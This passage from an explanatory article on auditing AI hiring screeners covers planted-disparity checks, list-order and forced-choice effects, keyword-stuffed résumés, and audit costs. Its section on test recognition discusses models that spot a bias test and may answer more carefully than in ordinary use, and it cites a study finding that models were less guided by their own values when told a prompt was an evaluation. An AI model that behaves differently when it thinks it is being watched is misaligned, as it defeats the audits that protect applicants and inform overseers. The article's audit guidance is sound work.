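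To check whether their analysis could have detected a gap, the researchers inserted artificial disparities of known size into the triage rankings and ran the same analysis on them.

| Planted gap | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found the two larger gaps, of roughly a quarter and half of a place, but not the smaller ones, which are closer to the sizes in dispute. Planting a disparity in the results also tests only the analysis, not whether the models inferred race from the names, which the researchers did not measure. An auditor who controls a copy of the scorer could test both by instructing it to deduct points from applicants it infers are Black and checking whether her audit finds the penalty, provided the model follows the instruction.

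The study also nearly reported a false effect. Under the original instructions, hiring ratings averaged 3.20 for Black applicants and 3.15 for white applicants. When the researchers reran some of the ratings with reworded instructions, the averages under one version were 3.01 and 3.43, so the new wording seemed to have created a large penalty for Black applicants.

The cause was how the researchers had assigned the names. In these reruns each application received only some of the 40 names, in a fixed rotation, and Black names appeared more often on weak applications. Under the original wording, the applications that carried Black names in the reruns had already averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those that carried white names. Once the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points. Matched pairs are meant to prevent this mistake. An auditor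 who reruns only part of her sample should confirm that each group of names still has the same applications.

The paper acknowledges several other limits. The profiles were synthetic, names were the only cue, and four of the five models ran with reasoning switched off. When reasoning was turned on for two models, the advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The paper also warns that its results do not certify any deployed system as fair.

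### List order and forced choices

The largest effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from the order in which applications were listed. The first application in a group of four gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic gap in the rankings was 0.049. The difference between the two effects was within the margin of error, so list order mattered about as much as any demographic trait, and perhaps more.

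The order of the candidates matters much more when the model has to choose one of them. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He ran each pair twice, swapping the names the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5 percent of the time. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* also reports a marked effect of list order, but similar selection rates across ethnic groups.

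Suppose an auditor always lists Greg before Jalen. A model whose choices are unaffected by names, but which picks the first option as often as Rozado's models did, would choose Greg in 63.5 percent of pairs and Jalen in 36.5 percent. The auditor would report a racial gap of 27 percentage points that was caused entirely by the listing order. Running every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels this effect.

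Running both orders removes the effect of order from the audit but not from the employer's system. If the employer's software lists applicants alphabetically, Baker always comes before Washington, and Jalen is at a disadvantage even if the model ignores race. An auditor of a deployed system therefore needs to know how it orders applicants.

The favored position can also depend on the quality of the résumés. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested three small models, all since superseded, and found that they tended to choose the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. Order could override a model's preference as well as break ties. In one case, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as another over repeated runs, yet the order could still make it pick the less favored one.

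A forced choice can also enlarge a slight preference for a name. When the models Rozado tested scored each résumé alone from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible, and no model showed a significant difference. Suppose a model favors one of two equal résumés by a tenth of a point. Whole-number scores will usually hide this, but a model that has to pick a winner may choose the same person nearly every time. Even pronouns affected the forced choices, with candidates who had "he/him" or "she/her" after their names winning 53 percent of the time against candidates who didn't.

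Chen and Xiao (2026) found a much larger effect in *Beyond the Name*. They made 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés, most of which included community activities and interests that suggested an ethnic background, and had nine open models compare them in pairs. When the models had to choose, the results implied a selection rate only 0.39 times that of Anglo applicants, far below the four-fifths threshold. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94 percent of the pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

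Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious because list order and a preference for longer résumés drove the choices. But software that must pick one applicant to interview would make such choices about real people. Allowing ties, on the other hand, can hide a preference that would decide a real case. The auditor should follow the employer's rule on ties and run the other version of the test as a check.

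The format does not always change the size of a disparity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models in direct comparisons and in a procedure that scored applicants and then shortlisted them. The average disparity between groups was similar in both.

### When a model can recognize the test

A model that recognizes a bias test might answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what each one was for. Some models chose from a list of purposes that included a fairness test, and in separate runs they answered in their own words.

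| Four applications in one request | Tied | Identified as a fairness test from the list | Described as a fairness or bias test in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical except for names signaling four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighborhood, with names from one group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different in quality, with names signaling four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
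| Different in quality, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

Including "fairness test" in the list evidently led models to choose it, since they picked it for 74 percent of the groups in the last row, which contained no racial contrast. The models' own descriptions are a better guide to what they recognized, though the researchers sorted them with a simple keyword rule. By that measure, models recognized the transparent tests but almost never the disguised ones.

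Recognition does not prove that the models were hiding a preference. They tied applications that differed only in a hobby just as consistently as those that differed in race, and a tie is the sensible answer when two applicants are equally qualified. Lukk found that models rarely split money equally when only the cause of the hardship varied, and took this as a sign that equal splitting was specific to race and sex. But a hobby is the better comparison because, unlike the cause of a hardship, it is not a plausible reason to give someone more money.

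An auditor can avoid much of this problem by sending Greg's and Jalen's résumés in separate requests, so that the model never sees them together. When models described single applications in their own words, none of their answers was classified as describing a fairness test.

Test-like wording can still affect the answers. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models prompts about physical traits such as long hair or a moustache. When the prompts looked more like a test or mentioned gender, the models shifted from "he" toward "they." Some of this shift is unsurprising, because asking for a "gendered pronoun" is a different question from asking for a word. Gao and Kreiss compare the effect to psychology experiments in which people respond to what the task seems to demand, but they do not claim that the models have a separate internal state for tests.

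*Value Leakage* (2026) found that almost all the models it tested were much less influenced by their own values when told that a prompt was an evaluation. This bias was not demographic, and the experiment does not show how often models recognize a test without being told.

The rental agents in Freiberg and Squires' cases posed a similar problem because they discriminated only when the testers returned. In both settings, a test that resembles ordinary business is more informative than a simple one.

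The comparison between agents and models has limits. An agent who knows the law has a motive to conceal discrimination, but a model that rates two identical résumés equally may be right to do so. The agent's later conduct also concerned the same apartment, but a disguised prompt gives the model different applications, and that difference could change the result. Although an agent may become suspicious after several similar inquiries, a model usually handles each separate request without a record of earlier ones.

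### What realistic detail changes

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with short hiring prompts that told the model not to discriminate. Racial gaps were close to zero, in line with Tamkin and colleagues' finding that an added instruction removed most of the disparity. When Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, differences in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points, always favoring Black over white candidates and women over men.

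In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Adding Meta's description of its culture to the prompt produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the researchers also told them to be selective. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never acknowledged race or sex.

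Asking for reasons is not a reliable remedy either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, it tended to increase bias, although the effect varied by model.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity had caused the gap, but the gap persisted when they removed that language. The demand for selectivity may instead put more applicants near the cut-off, where a slight preference changes the outcome.

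The most similar later studies found smaller gaps, but they did not repeat this experiment. Gao and colleagues included the employer's name, job title and location from real postings. Among models released in 2024 or later, the largest racial gap was 3 points, also in favor of Black names. Chen and Xiao gave nine open models a job description with each résumé and asked for a score from 0 to 100. Any difference between minority and Anglo applicants that the models shared was below 0.13 points.

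These studies used different models, and neither combined a description of company culture with a demand for selectivity. Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, which real screeners normally have, and their models are now old. Their 12-point figure shows that added context can create a gap in a model that passed a simpler test, but it is a poor estimate of the gap in any current product. The figure also weakens a vendor's defense based on short-prompt tests, especially if the product adds an employer's own instructions.

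### A screener that cannot judge résumés

A scorer can also pass an audit because its scores depend little on what a résumé contains. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) calls this an "illusion of neutrality." Webster tested eight consumer AI services for it. Grok 3 gave the finance and human resources résumés the same average score under every group of names. Webster then submitted résumés for the wrong jobs.

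For a human resources job, Grok 3 scored a qualified candidate 92, a call-center manager with a graphic design degree 92 and a finance manager 89. ChatGPT's faster version gave the same candidates 83, 61 and 24. Webster also wrote a résumé about service-industry work and stuffed it with financial terms, including a reference to overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok 3 scored it 92 for a finance director job and gave 15 to an irrelevant résumé without those terms.

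The score of 15 shows that Grok 3 could identify some unsuitable candidates, so it is an overstatement to say it could not judge résumés. Webster also used only a few résumés, on services from mid-2025. Even so, equal scores for Greg and Jalen are uninformative if the scorer gives nearly everyone the same score.

How much that point matters in court depends on the legal claim. A scorer that gives every applicant 92 has not treated anyone worse because of race, even if its scores don't help the employer choose among them. But a vendor could not cite those scores as evidence that its product evaluates people fairly on their qualifications. An employer defending a disparate-impact claim would also have trouble arguing that such a scorer is job related.

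Webster's results also show that comparing a named résumé with an anonymous one can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the underqualified candidate about 19 points lower with Black men's names than with the name redacted, and about 21 points lower with white men's names. An auditor who compared only the Black men's names with the redacted version would have reported severe racial bias.

### What the checks cost

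Vohra and Ravikiran published the number of requests for each part of their audit, which shows roughly how many it takes to audit one model on one kind of decision. The competence figure assumes an auditor runs Webster's six mismatched pairings and two irrelevant résumés three times each.

| Check | Problem it can reveal | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings | A gap that appears in only one format | 480 + 480 + 600 |
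| Rotate the order of applicants in the rankings | An effect of list position | None extra |
| Include ranking groups with no demographic contrast | A gap produced by noise or by the design | 150 of the 600 |
| Reword the instructions twice | A gap that depends on the wording | 320 |
| Ask the model to describe the purpose of its requests | A test that the model recognizes | 200 |
| Plant a known disparity in the results | An analysis that could not detect a gap | None extra |
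| Submit résumés for the wrong jobs and résumés full of keywords | A scorer that cannot judge qualifications | 24 |

The whole list requires about 2,100 short requests, most of which an auditor can automate. Greater precision takes more work, and narrowing the estimate for hiring rankings took another 600 groups per model. Planting a control inside a copy of the scorer would also require running the pairs a second time.

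Matching the employer's real conditions is harder. An outside auditor can copy a company's description of itself from its careers page and rerun her paired prompts with it. But she will usually need the employer's cooperation, a regulator's demand or legal discovery to learn the actual instructions given to the software, how it orders applicants and whether it allows ties.

Before filing a complaint, an auditor could reasonably use the format the product appears to use, run any side-by-side pairs in both orders, and add the 24 competence requests. A vendor that cites an audit as evidence of equal treatment should run the whole list, because it has access that an outsider lacks. If the formats produce different results, a court deciding a claim against one employer should give the most weight to results from the format that employer used.
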